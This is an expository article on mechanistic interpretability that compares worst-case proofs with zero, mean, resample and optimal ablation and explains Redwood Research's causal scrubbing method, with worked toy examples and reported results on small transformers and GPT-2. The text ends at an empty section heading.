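# Worst-case bounds versus typical replacement for the unexplained parts of a neural network

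## Explanations of a network and the parts they leave out

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs by identifying the algorithm that its learned parameters carry out. An explanation of a particular behaviour consists of a list of the components that matter for it, a statement of what each one computes, and a claim that the rest of the network is irrelevant. That last claim is hard to check because the rest of the network still runs every time, so anyone testing the explanation has to decide how to treat those remaining parts. One option is to replace their values with typical ones and measure whether the behaviour persists. The other is to assume that they take the most harmful values possible and try to prove that the behaviour persists anyway. The same explanation can pass one test and fail the other, and the two tests support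 different claims about unusual inputs.

### A network as a graph of computations

A neural network is a long calculation and, like any calculation, can be drawn as a graph, called the computational graph. Each node is a computation, and an edge from one node to another means that the result of the first goes into the second. A node's activation is the number, or more often the list of numbers, that it produces when the network runs on a given input. Training fixes the network's weights, which are the same for every input, whereas the activations change with the input.

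The same network can be drawn as many different computational graphs. A researcher can split a sum into its terms, or group several computations into one node, without changing any output. *Causal Scrubbing*, a method that the AI safety research group Redwood Research developed for testing explanations, relies on this freedom and allows any new graph that gives the same result as the old one on every input in the dataset.

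Most of the work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which begins as a learned vector for that token (the embedding). Two kinds of component then add to it. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, blocks of simple units called neurons) process each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that this makes the residual stream a plain sum. At any depth in the network,

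residual stream = embedding + outputs of all earlier attention heads + outputs of all earlier MLP layers.

Textbooks usually present the heads of a layer as one block, with their results stacked together and multiplied by a single large matrix. Cutting that matrix into one piece per head gives exactly the same answer, so each head has its own term in the sum. The terms interact, though, because later heads and MLP layers take an early head's output as part of their input. An early head therefore affects the output both directly, through its own term, and indirectly, through later heads and MLP layers.

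The network's last matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one raw score for each token that could come next. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The loss measures how wrong the prediction was. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token, which is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. To compare two whole predictions, P and Q, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all tokens of P × log(P/Q). It is zero when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise.

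Even small language models have large graphs. The models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have two to four billion parameters, and each contains between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks. Treating every MLP neuron as a node raises the count to between 229,376 and 350,208.

### What an explanation claims, and what remains

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that the low-level causal facts about a neural network are already fully known, since its weights and arithmetic determine every output. These facts explain the network completely but teach a human reader nothing. A useful explanation is far smaller than the network, so it must leave a great deal out.

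The most common kind of explanation is a circuit, a small subgraph that is supposed to be responsible for a behaviour. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that circuits often contain less than 5% of a model's edges. Redwood Research defines an explanation more strictly, as a graph of the network, a much smaller graph that a human can understand, and a mapping that pairs each node of the small graph with a node of the network. Suppose one node of the small graph checks whether the first number in the input exceeds 3. Pairing this node with an activation A amounts to claiming that A represents the answer to that check and that nothing else in the input matters to A. The explanation implies that any unpaired node of the network is unimportant.

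Redwood Research applied this to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The residual stream just before the output is a sum with a term for each head, and the team claimed that only three of those terms mattered. They grouped the rest into a single node labelled "other terms".

The components left out are only part of what an explanation fails to cover. Descriptions of the components that it does include are nearly always approximate. Whatever the description, one can still write

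component = simplified description + difference,

and this holds exactly, because the difference is by definition whatever makes the two sides equal. In the parentheses model, for instance, the team described the output of one early head as a function of the proportion of open parentheses in the string. The actual output deviated somewhat from that function, and they classed the deviation as unimportant too.

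Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a second toy model in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Their explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. How strongly the head attends to a number depends mainly on a 64-by-64 table, with a row for each possible last number in the sequence and a column for each number the head might attend to. If the explanation were exactly right, every row would contain the same rising curve. It is almost right, since the curve accounts for a component of the table about 600 times stronger than the next strongest. Subtracting the curve leaves a table of small entries with no obvious pattern.

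In large language models the differences are substantial. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a second network to imitate the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model, using units (features) that are easier to interpret than neurons. When the imitation replaced the real MLP layers, the model's top choice of next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easy cases. To study a single prompt, they added back the difference between each real MLP output and its imitation as a separate error node, which makes the match exact by construction. These error nodes have no incoming edges in the resulting graph, so the graph doesn't explain where the errors come from. The researchers also held the attention patterns fixed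 at their values for that prompt, so the graph doesn't explain why the model moved information from one position to another. Finally, they pruned the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which reduced the behaviour explained by roughly 20%.

The unexplained remainder consists of the components that the explanation omits, the inputs that it declares irrelevant to the components it keeps, and the differences between real components and their descriptions. It depends on the explanation as well as the network, because one method may well include a head that another omits. When Li and Subramani ran two automatic methods for finding circuits on the same models and tasks, on average only 23% of the heads and MLP blocks in at least one of the two circuits were in both.

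### Scoring a behaviour

To ask whether the remainder matters, one needs a number that says how well the network does. Call it the behaviour score. It has two ingredients: an input distribution D, which assigns a probability to every possible input, and a function f, which gives a number for how the network does on a single input x. The score is the expected value

E[f(x)], with x drawn from D,

or in plain words the average of f over inputs, weighted by how likely each one is. For the largest-of-four task Gross and colleagues took D to be uniform over all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences and set f to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The behaviour score is then the accuracy, which averaged 0.9992 over their 151 models. With so few possible inputs a computer can run them all. For a language model D might be text from the web and f the loss, and a researcher can only estimate the score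 from a sample.

An explanation is specific to the dataset D on which it is evaluated. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that tends to predict token B after token A if the pair AB appeared earlier in the prompt. To study that tendency, one builds a dataset containing only prompts in which A appears again after an earlier AB. Doing well on this dataset doesn't show that the explanation holds on ordinary text.

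A good score for the explained part alone does not yet make the explanation faithful, which means that it reproduces what the full network does, mistakes included. The usual test runs the network with everything outside the circuit ablated. To ablate a component is to replace its output with something that carries no information about the current input. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) gives the common formula:

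faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Faithfulness is (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)), where m(M) is the behaviour score of the full model, m(C) is the score with only the circuit intact, and m(∅) is the score with every head ablated. If the full model has an accuracy of 0.9, the circuit 0.8 and the fully ablated model 0.1, faithfulness is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. The full model has a faithfulness of 1 by definition.

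The formula compares averages, so errors can cancel. A circuit that got one half of the inputs right would score a perfect 1 against a model that got only the other half right. *MechRL* (2026) instead measures the KL divergence between the circuit's and the model's next-token predictions on the same input. KL divergence is never negative, so gaps on different inputs cannot cancel.

The result of an ablation depends on how the researcher does it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define the procedure, including whether to ablate nodes or single edges, at which token positions to ablate, and what to put in place of the original activation (zero, an average, noise, or the activation from another input).

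### Measuring with typical values or proving with the worst

These replacement values all represent either what the remainder ordinarily does or its absence. The researcher substitutes them, runs the network on a sample, and records the score. Causal scrubbing is the most thorough version because it simultaneously swaps in activations from other inputs everywhere the explanation permits.

In a proof, by contrast, the researcher first establishes a range that the remainder cannot leave, then sets the remainder to the most damaging values in that range (pessimal ablation) and checks whether the network still gets the right answer. This gives a lower bound b on the behaviour score, guaranteeing that E[f(x)] ≥ b.

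Suppose a network answers correctly whenever 2 + e is positive, where 2 is the explained part and e is the unexplained remainder. On every test input, e lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but the narrowest range anyone can prove with little computation is −3 to 3.

- Replace e with its value on another test input: the total is at least 1.5, and measured accuracy is 100%.
- Set e to −3: the total is −1, and the proved accuracy is "at least 0%".

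The second result is a vacuous bound, meaning that it is true but uninformative. It does not contradict the first. Neither calculation shows whether e stays at or above −0.5 on every input or reaches −3 on some input that the test missed.

In Gross and colleagues' explanation of the largest-of-four models, the head's attention depends on the numbers but not on their order. When they deleted the order-dependent part of the attention calculation, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. The explanation also treats the direct path as negligible. Through this path, the last number influences the output without passing through the head. One of their short proofs put a crude worst-case limit on the leftover part of the path and could guarantee an accuracy of only about 0.0003%. A more careful limit on the same leftover raised the guarantee to 63%.

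### Rare inputs

A rare input is one so improbable under D that a test sample is unlikely to contain it. If an input, or a class of inputs, has probability p, a sample of n inputs includes at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p of one in a million and a sample of 10,000, the probability is about 1%.

Running more tests does not help as much as one might hope, because the behaviour score itself hardly registers such inputs. Split the average into its two parts:

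E[f] = (1 − p) × (average of f on ordinary inputs) + p × (average of f on rare inputs).

A network that is right on every ordinary input but wrong on a rare kind that makes up one input in a million has an accuracy of 99.9999%, so the failure lowers its accuracy by 0.0001 percentage points. The accuracies of Gross and colleagues' 151 models, which differ only in their random starting point, have a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, about 1,500 times as much. Loss is a little more sensitive because it has no upper limit, but the loss on the rare inputs would have to be around 10,000 to raise the average by 0.01.

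Rare failures can still matter. A system that handles a billion requests will receive a one-in-a-million input about a thousand times, and someone who wants to cause a failure can search for an input that triggers it. Redwood Research listed possible uses for tests of explanations, including judging whether a model's internals imply bad behaviour that random sampling would struggle to find, because it occurs only very rarely or only on inputs unlike the training data.

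How rare an exception is depends on the input distribution D. In the largest-of-four models, the claim that the head copies the number it attends to holds for all but roughly the seven smallest numbers. The claim fails when the largest of the four is one of those seven, which requires all four numbers to be that small. This happens in a little over 0.01% of sequences drawn uniformly, but it would happen in every sequence under a distribution that produced only numbers from 0 to 6.

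## Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

The input distribution D determines how rare an exception is, and it also supplies the typical values that researchers substitute for the parts an explanation leaves out. If A is one of these components, A(x) is its output on input x. M(x) is the network's prediction on x, and M(x, a) is its prediction when researchers fix A's output at a and let the rest of the network run as usual. Four choices of a are common, and each tests a different claim about A.

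| Replacement | Value of a | Claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The network predicts as well when A adds nothing |
| Mean ablation | E[A(X′)], the average output over inputs X′ from D | The network predicts as well when A adds the same average every time |
| Resample ablation | A(X′), the output on one input X′ drawn from D at random | The network predicts as well when A takes one of its usual values, with no connection to the current input |
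| Optimal ablation | a*, the constant that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))] | Some constant could stand in for A |

Here L is a loss, usually the KL divergence, that compares the ablated prediction with the original one. The average of L after an ablation is called the ablation loss gap. None of the four replacement values depends on the current input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call any replacement with this property a total ablation.

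### What it means for a part not to matter

Redwood Research's 2022 argument for resampling starts from what people mean when they call part of a network unimportant. They can't mean that the network never uses the part's output, because replacing that output with enormous numbers or NaN (the value a computer stores for an undefined result) would destroy a real network's behaviour, whereas an unused output could be replaced with anything.

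Redwood Research thinks the claim worth testing is that the part's output carries no information relevant to the task. Later layers may still depend on the distribution of the part's outputs, including their usual size and region, as long as they don't depend on which output goes with which input. Resample ablation tests this claim by replacing the part's output with its output on another random input. This preserves the distribution of outputs and removes only their connection to the correct answer.

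Setting A to zero or to its mean measures the performance of a slightly different network, in which A is a constant. Redwood Research described three ways this measurement can mislead.

One problem with replacing a component's output with a constant, such as zero or the mean, is that the constant may be off distribution, meaning the component never produces it. Suppose a module outputs pairs of numbers that are spread evenly around a ring. Their mean is the centre of the ring, where no real output falls. Training never shaped how later layers respond to such a value, so the ablated network may perform worse or better than it should. Zero is a little easier to defend if training used dropout, which sets random activations to zero so that the network learns to work without them. But even then, Redwood Research points out that it is rarely clear how the network handles dropout internally.

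Ablation can also change the score unpredictably. Suppose a network estimates some quantity, and setting a certain module to its mean raises the estimates even though the module is irrelevant on the data in question. The replacement value then makes the module look useful on inputs where the network tends to guess too high, because ablation raises the estimates further, and harmful on inputs where it tends to guess too low, because ablation improves them.

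The last complaint is that replacing an activation with a constant removes variation that the network may depend on. Redwood Research's example is a network with three modules, trained with dropout. It normally computes its answer from M1 and M2, but when dropout knocks out M2, it falls back on M3 and does almost as well. If M2's mean is zero, zero ablation and mean ablation both give the later layers the same input as dropout does, so M3 takes over, the score barely changes, and M2 appears to do nothing. Resampling M2 leaves it active but with the wrong content, and the score drops. Redwood Research concedes that the example is somewhat unrealistic.

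### A remainder that the network squares

A small example shows how the replacements differ. Suppose the unexplained remainder r is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the next step in the network computes r². The result is 1 on every input, so the sign of r doesn't affect anything downstream, and the claim that r carries no relevant information is true.

- Zero and mean ablation both set r to 0, because the average of +1 and −1 is 0. The next step gives 0, which is wrong every time.
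- Resample ablation sets r to +1 or −1, and the next step gives 1.
- Optimal ablation looks for the best constant, which is 1 (−1 does equally well), and the next step gives 1.

Mean ablation fails here because the square of r's average differs from the average of r² by the variance of r, which is 1. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best possible constant if the network's output depends on A only through multiplication and addition, the multiplier is statistically independent of A, and the loss is squared error. But most of the computation downstream of a component in a transformer is far from linear, and there the mean can be an arbitrarily poor substitute.

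### When a resampled value asserts something false

Now suppose the next step passes r on unchanged, so the correct output is r. Mean ablation gives 0, which is always off by 1, so its average squared error is 1. Resampling is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its average squared error is 2. Both replacements remove everything A conveyed about the input, but resampling has twice the average squared error because half the time it inserts the opposite value.

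Li and Janson give a sharper example. A classifier has two possible inputs, x and x′, and relies entirely on A to tell them apart. It gives all its probability to one of two labels on x and to the other on x′. If A's information vanished, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of one half, and the KL divergence from its original prediction would be log 2, or about 0.69. Replacing A(x) with A(x′) in a run on x instead makes the classifier certain of the wrong label, so the KL divergence is infinite.

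They call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that the network needed. Spoofing inserts information that isn't true of the input. The network may then treat x as some other input, as the classifier does. Or the new value may contradict what the untouched components convey about x, which gives later layers a combination that never came up in training.

A contradiction of this kind can make a redundant part look essential. Suppose the explained part e is the correct answer, +1 or −1, the remainder r is an exact copy of e, and the network answers with the sign of e + r. If r is replaced by its mean of 0, the answer is always right. If r is resampled, it cancels e half the time, so the sum is 0 and the network gives no answer.

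This toy example has the same structure as Redwood Research's network with a backup module, and it shows where the two groups disagree. Redwood Research wants to know whether r carries information that the network uses. It does, so resampling correctly penalises an explanation that consists of e alone, which is wrong about how the network reaches its answer. Li and Janson want to know how well the network could have done without r. It could have done perfectly with e alone, so for their question resampling exaggerates r's importance.

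Li and Janson also dispute that resampling keeps a network on distribution. The values of a layer's other neurons usually nearly determine the value of any one neuron, so changing a single component, even to a value that is realistic on its own, almost always produces a combination of activations that the network has never processed.

### The constant that does least harm

Li and Janson use optimal ablation to measure how well the network could do without A, and they prove that no total ablation can have a smaller loss gap. Let g(a) be the average loss when A is fixed at the value a on every input, and let a* be the value that minimizes it. A total ablation picks its value without looking at the input, either as a constant or at random, so its loss is an average of g(a) over the values it might pick. That average can't be lower than g(a*). Since a* also gives the later layers no information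 about the input, Li and Janson attribute any excess in another total ablation's loss gap entirely to spoofing.

There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent until the loss stops falling.

They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, using the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Its prompts are sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Anna gave a ball to", which should continue with "Tom". They ablated each of the model's 156 attention heads and MLP blocks separately. They also tried counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a copy of the prompt that has the names swapped for random others. This is not a total ablation, because the copy shares most of its words with the original prompt and may still provide useful information about it.

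| Replacement | Average loss gap over the components | Optimal ablation's gap as a share of this gap (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% |

By Li and Janson's estimate, most of the importance that zero, mean and resample ablation assigned to a typical component came from the replacement value. Optimal ablation also ranked the components similarly to counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

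Ablating everything outside a circuit gave the same pattern. For the best 1,000-edge circuits found under each method (the model has 32,491 edges), the loss gap under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. Resampling does especially badly on this task because the prompts come from sentence templates with different structures. Another prompt chosen at random often has an unrelated word at the same position, and its activation there conflicts with the surrounding text. On a second task, where every prompt follows one template about the years in which something began and ended, resampling raised the loss relatively little.

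The proof guarantees that optimal ablation comes out lowest, so that result is no evidence in its favour. The size of the difference is more informative, and so is a comparison with circuits that researchers worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-made IOI circuit had a loss gap only 29% lower. Under the other methods, automatic searches found circuits with fewer edges and gaps 84–85% lower. Li and Janson take this to suggest that the older methods had been penalising good circuits for spoofing. This inference assumes that the hand-made circuits were close to right.

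They name two limits of optimal ablation. If a component always conveys strong and exact information, it may have no neutral value, and every constant will spoof to some degree. The fitted constants may also bring out mechanisms that the network didn't previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely on a sufficiently complex task, because keeping many dormant routes to the same answer would waste capacity. But Redwood Research's backup module is such a route, and training with dropout encourages a network to keep one.

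### A circuit defined by its average surroundings

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the hand-made IOI circuit, one of the most studied circuits in language models. The paper used mean ablation to define the circuit's behaviour as whatever GPT-2 small did with everything outside the circuit held at its mean. It took these means over a second set of prompts instead of the IOI prompts. The second set used the same 15 templates, but with three different names in place of two, so that no name repeated and there was no correct answer. Each token position had its own average, using about seven prompts per template.

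The circuit's score was its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name in the prompt. With the rest of the model ablated, the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* points out that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the chosen prompts and keep whatever is constant. All of the three-name prompts call for a name at the end, so the ablated heads still supply that context. The 87% therefore measures how well the circuit picks the right name when the model already has the context that a name comes next. A researcher who wanted the circuit to include the mechanism for predicting a name rather than some other word would have to use zero ablation, which removes that context too.

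Mean ablation can also preserve information it is meant to remove. When averaging activations over IOI prompts at each position, Li and Janson noticed that only the longest prompt would reach the last position, so the mean there would be that prompt's own activation. They pooled the later positions to avoid this.

### Scores that change with the method

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reruns the IOI test with changes that all look reasonable. Replacing the means with activations from random three-name prompts systematically lowers the score when whole nodes are ablated. Ablating single edges instead raises the score substantially. Ablating at every token position, rather than only those the circuit leaves out, lowers it. The combination closest to Wang and colleagues' proposal, which ablates edges at specific positions, has a median score well above 100%, meaning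 that the circuit alone favors the correct name more strongly than the whole model does.

Smaller details also affect the score, which rises steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. Averaging the logit differences first and then taking the percentage gives a lower score than taking a percentage for each prompt and averaging those. If the original researchers had made other choices, they might have kept different edges and arrived at a different account of the algorithm.

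A network can have more than one correct circuit, even when its algorithm is known. The same study shows this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into the weights of a small transformer. One such program outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. In the compiled network, an edge runs from the input to an attention head, which uses it only to get the position of each token. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling leaves this information intact and the edge is unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it and the edge is essential. The correct circuit therefore depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task.

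Earlier researchers ran three automatic circuit-finding methods on these networks. The methods used resampling or an approximation to it, but the researchers compared the results with the zero-ablation circuit and concluded that all three fell short. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* adjusted two of the methods to work on edges and compared the results with the resampling circuit instead. All three methods recovered that circuit perfectly.

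The choice of ablation method doesn't always matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a language model doing off-by-one addition, where every answer should be one more than the true sum. Ablating the heads that add the extra one reduced off-by-one accuracy to 0% and raised ordinary addition accuracy to 100%. The result was the same with zero ablation, with the mean over 100 ordinary addition problems, and with a replacement chosen separately for each problem. These heads had one clear function, and ordinary addition was an obvious default without them. The replacement value can matter more when a behaviour is spread over many components that each contribute a little.

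### What researchers choose in practice

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) chose counterfactual activations for *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. They argue, much as Redwood Research does, that a component should only take values it would really produce. But they pair each prompt with fixed counterfactuals, whereas Redwood Research draws one at random. They acknowledge that this pairing largely defines the task. If the counterfactual replaces one name in an IOI prompt with a random name, the test is for a circuit that prefers the right name to a random one, which is not the same as producing the right name.

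Mueller and colleagues also compared replacements for finding circuits, using a fast method that estimates each edge's importance from gradients. Their score measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1 across a range of circuit sizes, so 0 is best. On IOI in GPT-2 small, counterfactual ablation scored 0.03, mean ablation 0.29 and optimal ablation 0.30. On the larger Qwen-2.5 model, the scores were much closer, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16 respectively. They say they expected counterfactual ablation to score best because the scoring also used it.

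They made a fairer comparison on a model they had trained to contain a known circuit. They measured how well each method separated the edges in that circuit from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mean ablation scored 0.78, optimal ablation 0.77 and counterfactual ablation 0.73, so the order reversed, though by a small margin. To save computation, they fitted the constants for optimal ablation once, in advance, whereas Li and Janson fit them together with the circuit.

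Mean ablation remains common, but researchers take the mean over very different data. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections. They then pruned these models to the smallest circuit that could do a simple Python task, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and froze every pruned node at its mean over the whole training distribution. A mean over Python code in general contains much less information about the task than a mean over near-identical sentences, so the circuit has to compute more of what the task requires. The string-closing circuit still needed only 12 nodes and 9 edges to do the task almost perfectly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) instead takes the mean over the same dataset that it uses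 to score the circuit, so the ablated parts still supply whatever information those prompts share, even though they aren't counted in the circuit.

Other papers from 2026 are split in the same way. Li and Subramani call zero an arbitrary value but used zero ablation for their main experiments, then repeated them with mean ablation as a check. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) resamples every edge outside the circuit and treats the result as an upper bound on how well the circuit performs alone. This is hard to reconcile with Li and Janson's proof that, if the replacements are independent of the input, some set of constants does at least as well as the resampled values. Resampling can therefore understate how well the circuit can perform.

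*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the effect of a fixed set of attention heads three times, once by removing their output and twice by patching in activations, in opposite directions. It reports how much the effect changes across the three measurements and doesn't assume that all three would identify the same circuit.

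## Causal scrubbing and what its score means

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the parts inside it are enough to produce a behaviour, but a circuit can pass this test even if a researcher has described every part incorrectly. Causal scrubbing tests the descriptions too. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, presents it as a way to score a hypothesis about what information is present at every part of a model and how the model combines it. The method uses only resampled activations as replacements, to keep each part within its usual range of values.

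### The hypothesis and the swaps it permits

Redwood Research writes a hypothesis as h = (G, I, c), where G is the network's graph, I is the small interpretation graph, and c is the correspondence that pairs their nodes. G also includes the calculation of f, the loss or other number the researcher wants to explain.

Two inputs agree at a node of I if the node has the same value on both. For example, if a node checks whether the first number exceeds 3, an input starting with 5 agrees there with one starting with 8 but not with one starting with 2.

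The hypothesis permits two kinds of swap. If a node of G has a partner in I, a researcher may replace the node's activation on x with its activation on any other input that gives the partner the same value. If a node of G has no partner, the replacement may come from any input in the dataset. If the hypothesis is true, the average of f should stay the same after all of these swaps.

### Working backwards from the output

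A component often feeds several later ones and may matter to only some of them. The algorithm therefore unrolls G into a tree, with a separate copy of the component for each path from it to the output, so that each copy can run on a different input.

1. Draw a reference input x at random from the dataset and start at the output node.
2. Look at the nodes that feed the current node. Draw one random input and give every node without a partner in I its activation on that input.
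3. For each node that does have a partner, draw a new input from those that agree with x at the partner. This becomes the reference input for that node, and steps 2 and 3 repeat there.
4. On reaching the network's input, stop, and run the calculation forwards with everything drawn so far.

Repeating this for many reference inputs and averaging f gives the scrubbed score.

An example adapted from one of Redwood Research's illustrates the recursion. The input is three whole numbers from 0 to 9, and the correct answer is yes if any of them exceeds 3. Nodes A, B, C and E feed node D, which gives the network's answer. The hypothesis is that A, B and C each check whether a different number exceeds 3, that D combines the results with OR, and that E doesn't matter. Suppose the reference input is (5, 1, 2), for which the correct answer is yes.

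| Node | What it is supposed to compute | Value on its reference input | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Is any number above 3? | Yes, on (5, 1, 2) | (2, 7, 6) |
| A | Is the first number above 3? | No, on (2, 7, 6) | (1, 9, 4) |
| B | Is the second number above 3? | Yes, on (2, 7, 6) | (8, 4, 0) |
| C | Is the third number above 3? | Yes, on (2, 7, 6) | (0, 2, 5) |
| E | Nothing relevant | Any | (9, 3, 8) |

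D now receives four activations from four different inputs, none of which is (5, 1, 2). If the hypothesis is right, D still outputs yes. If the researcher has confused A with B, the test exposes the mistake. When the reference input has no number above 3, A runs on an input whose first number is low but whose second number, which A actually depends on, is random. Likewise, B runs on an input whose second number is low but whose first number, which B depends on, is random. With numbers drawn uniformly, at least one of the two nodes wrongly signals a high number 84% of the time.

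The graph I is used only to determine which swaps are allowed. As one researcher pointed out in the discussion of Redwood Research's post, the method compares the network's output with the network's own output after the swaps, never with the output of I. This differs from the theory of causal abstraction, although Geiger and colleagues count causal scrubbing among the methods their theory covers.

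Redwood Research proved that the inputs this procedure generates are as random as possible, in the sense of maximum entropy, given that the values arriving at each node of I must have the same joint distribution as on real data. A correlation between two parts of the network therefore survives scrubbing only if the hypothesis includes it.

The unrolling takes a lot of compute because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later guessed that nothing simpler would have worked, because he saw no way to get one number for a whole explanation without applying every intervention at once.

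### From a loss to a percentage

When f is the loss, Redwood Research converts the result into a percentage of loss recovered:

performance recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model) × 100%

L_model is the loss of the untouched network, and L_scrubbed is its loss after all the swaps. L_random is the loss after shuffling the network's outputs so that each is paired with a different input. A hypothesis that nothing in the network matters scores 0%, and a hypothesis that permits no harmful swap scores 100%. The score can also be negative or above 100%, and the team warned that it isn't very meaningful as a fraction.

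### Results on two small transformers

The parenthesis checker has three layers with two attention heads each. On random strings its loss is 0.0003, and shuffling its answers raises the loss to 4.30. A string is balanced if it has as many open as closed parentheses and the open ones never outnumber the closed ones when reading from the right. The team hypothesized that two heads check the totals and a third checks the order.

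| What the hypothesis specified | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Two heads compare the totals, and one head checks the order | 88% |
| The same, but the two heads also check that the string opens with an open parenthesis | 93% |
| Also, how the two heads get their information from a head in the first layer | 88% |
| How the remaining head checks the order, position by position | 77%, then 84% after a correction |
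| Both detailed accounts together | 72% |

The scores mostly fell as the team added detail, because each added statement permits more swaps. The 77% shows how harsh this can be. The head that checks the order looks for a violation anywhere in the string, and the scrub drew its input at each position, up to 40 of them, from a different string. Some sign of imbalance at one position was enough to make the network answer "unbalanced". The first-layer head measures the proportion of open parentheses from a given position onwards, but it also pays some attention to earlier positions, and the correction allowed for this. When the team combined the two detailed accounts, the total loss was roughly the sum of their separate losses.

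The other test concerned induction, the tendency to predict B after A if AB appeared earlier in the text. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022) examines it in a two-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLP layers. An attention head forms a query at the current position and a key at each position it can attend to, attends where the two match, and copies a value from there. In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. At the second A, an induction head in the second layer attends to the token marked "preceded by A", which is B, and copies it.

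The percentages here have a different baseline. Resampling only the induction heads raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and each score is the percentage of that 0.053 gap that was recovered. The evaluation also used only positions with tokens after which induction tends to help.

| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
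| Adds the average effect of the first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Intact heads replaced by a simpler description | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard account left out several things that the induction heads use. All the first-layer heads change a token's representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads had adapted to this. The induction heads also seemed to use more context than a single matching token, so a match on two tokens in a row might have a stronger effect than a match on one.

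The step to 91% came at a price, because it left four heads unscrubbed and so said little about them. Three of the four mostly attend to copies of the current token. In the first layer, attending to a copy gives the same result as attending to the token itself, so the team rewrote each head's output as

actual output = output if the head attended only to the current token + difference

and resampled the difference. This lowered the score to 86% but gave a more specific hypothesis. A further refinement, which treated the previous-token head as behaving differently around certain quotation marks and common words, brought the score to 89%.

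Redwood Research also tried the method on the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small. Variengien, who had helped find that circuit, let its paths include every MLP layer but no attention heads from outside the circuit. The other paths received a prompt with the same template but random names. Shlegeris later called the results mediocre.

### What the swaps cannot test

Redwood Research acknowledged from the start that causal scrubbing suits yes-or-no features but not continuous quantities. A swap requires two inputs to agree exactly in I, and they may almost never share the same value of a continuous quantity. A workaround is to write the activation as a predicted value plus an error, as with the induction heads, and scrub only the error. The team did this in the parenthesis checker, predicting a head's output from the proportion of open parentheses, and the score hardly changed.

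The dataset must also contain more than one input with the property that a hypothesis picks out. Otherwise, an input can only be swapped with itself, and the hypothesis passes without being tested. A reader suggested also making swaps that should damage the behaviour and checking that they do. The reply was that such swaps might take the model off distribution, so the test could fail even when the hypothesis was right.

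The method also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, because they permit the same swaps and so get the same score. Features that nearly always occur together get nearly the same score. In the parenthesis checker, the version that ignored the opening parenthesis scored 88%, and the team noted that this score alone gave no clear sign that anything was missing.

A node of I can also stand for a whole block of the network, and scrubbing then checks only what the block computes. If a researcher labels a block "sorts the list", the test doesn't distinguish between sorting algorithms. To test which algorithm the block uses, the researcher can write a hypothesis with a node for each step.

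### Why a false hypothesis can pass

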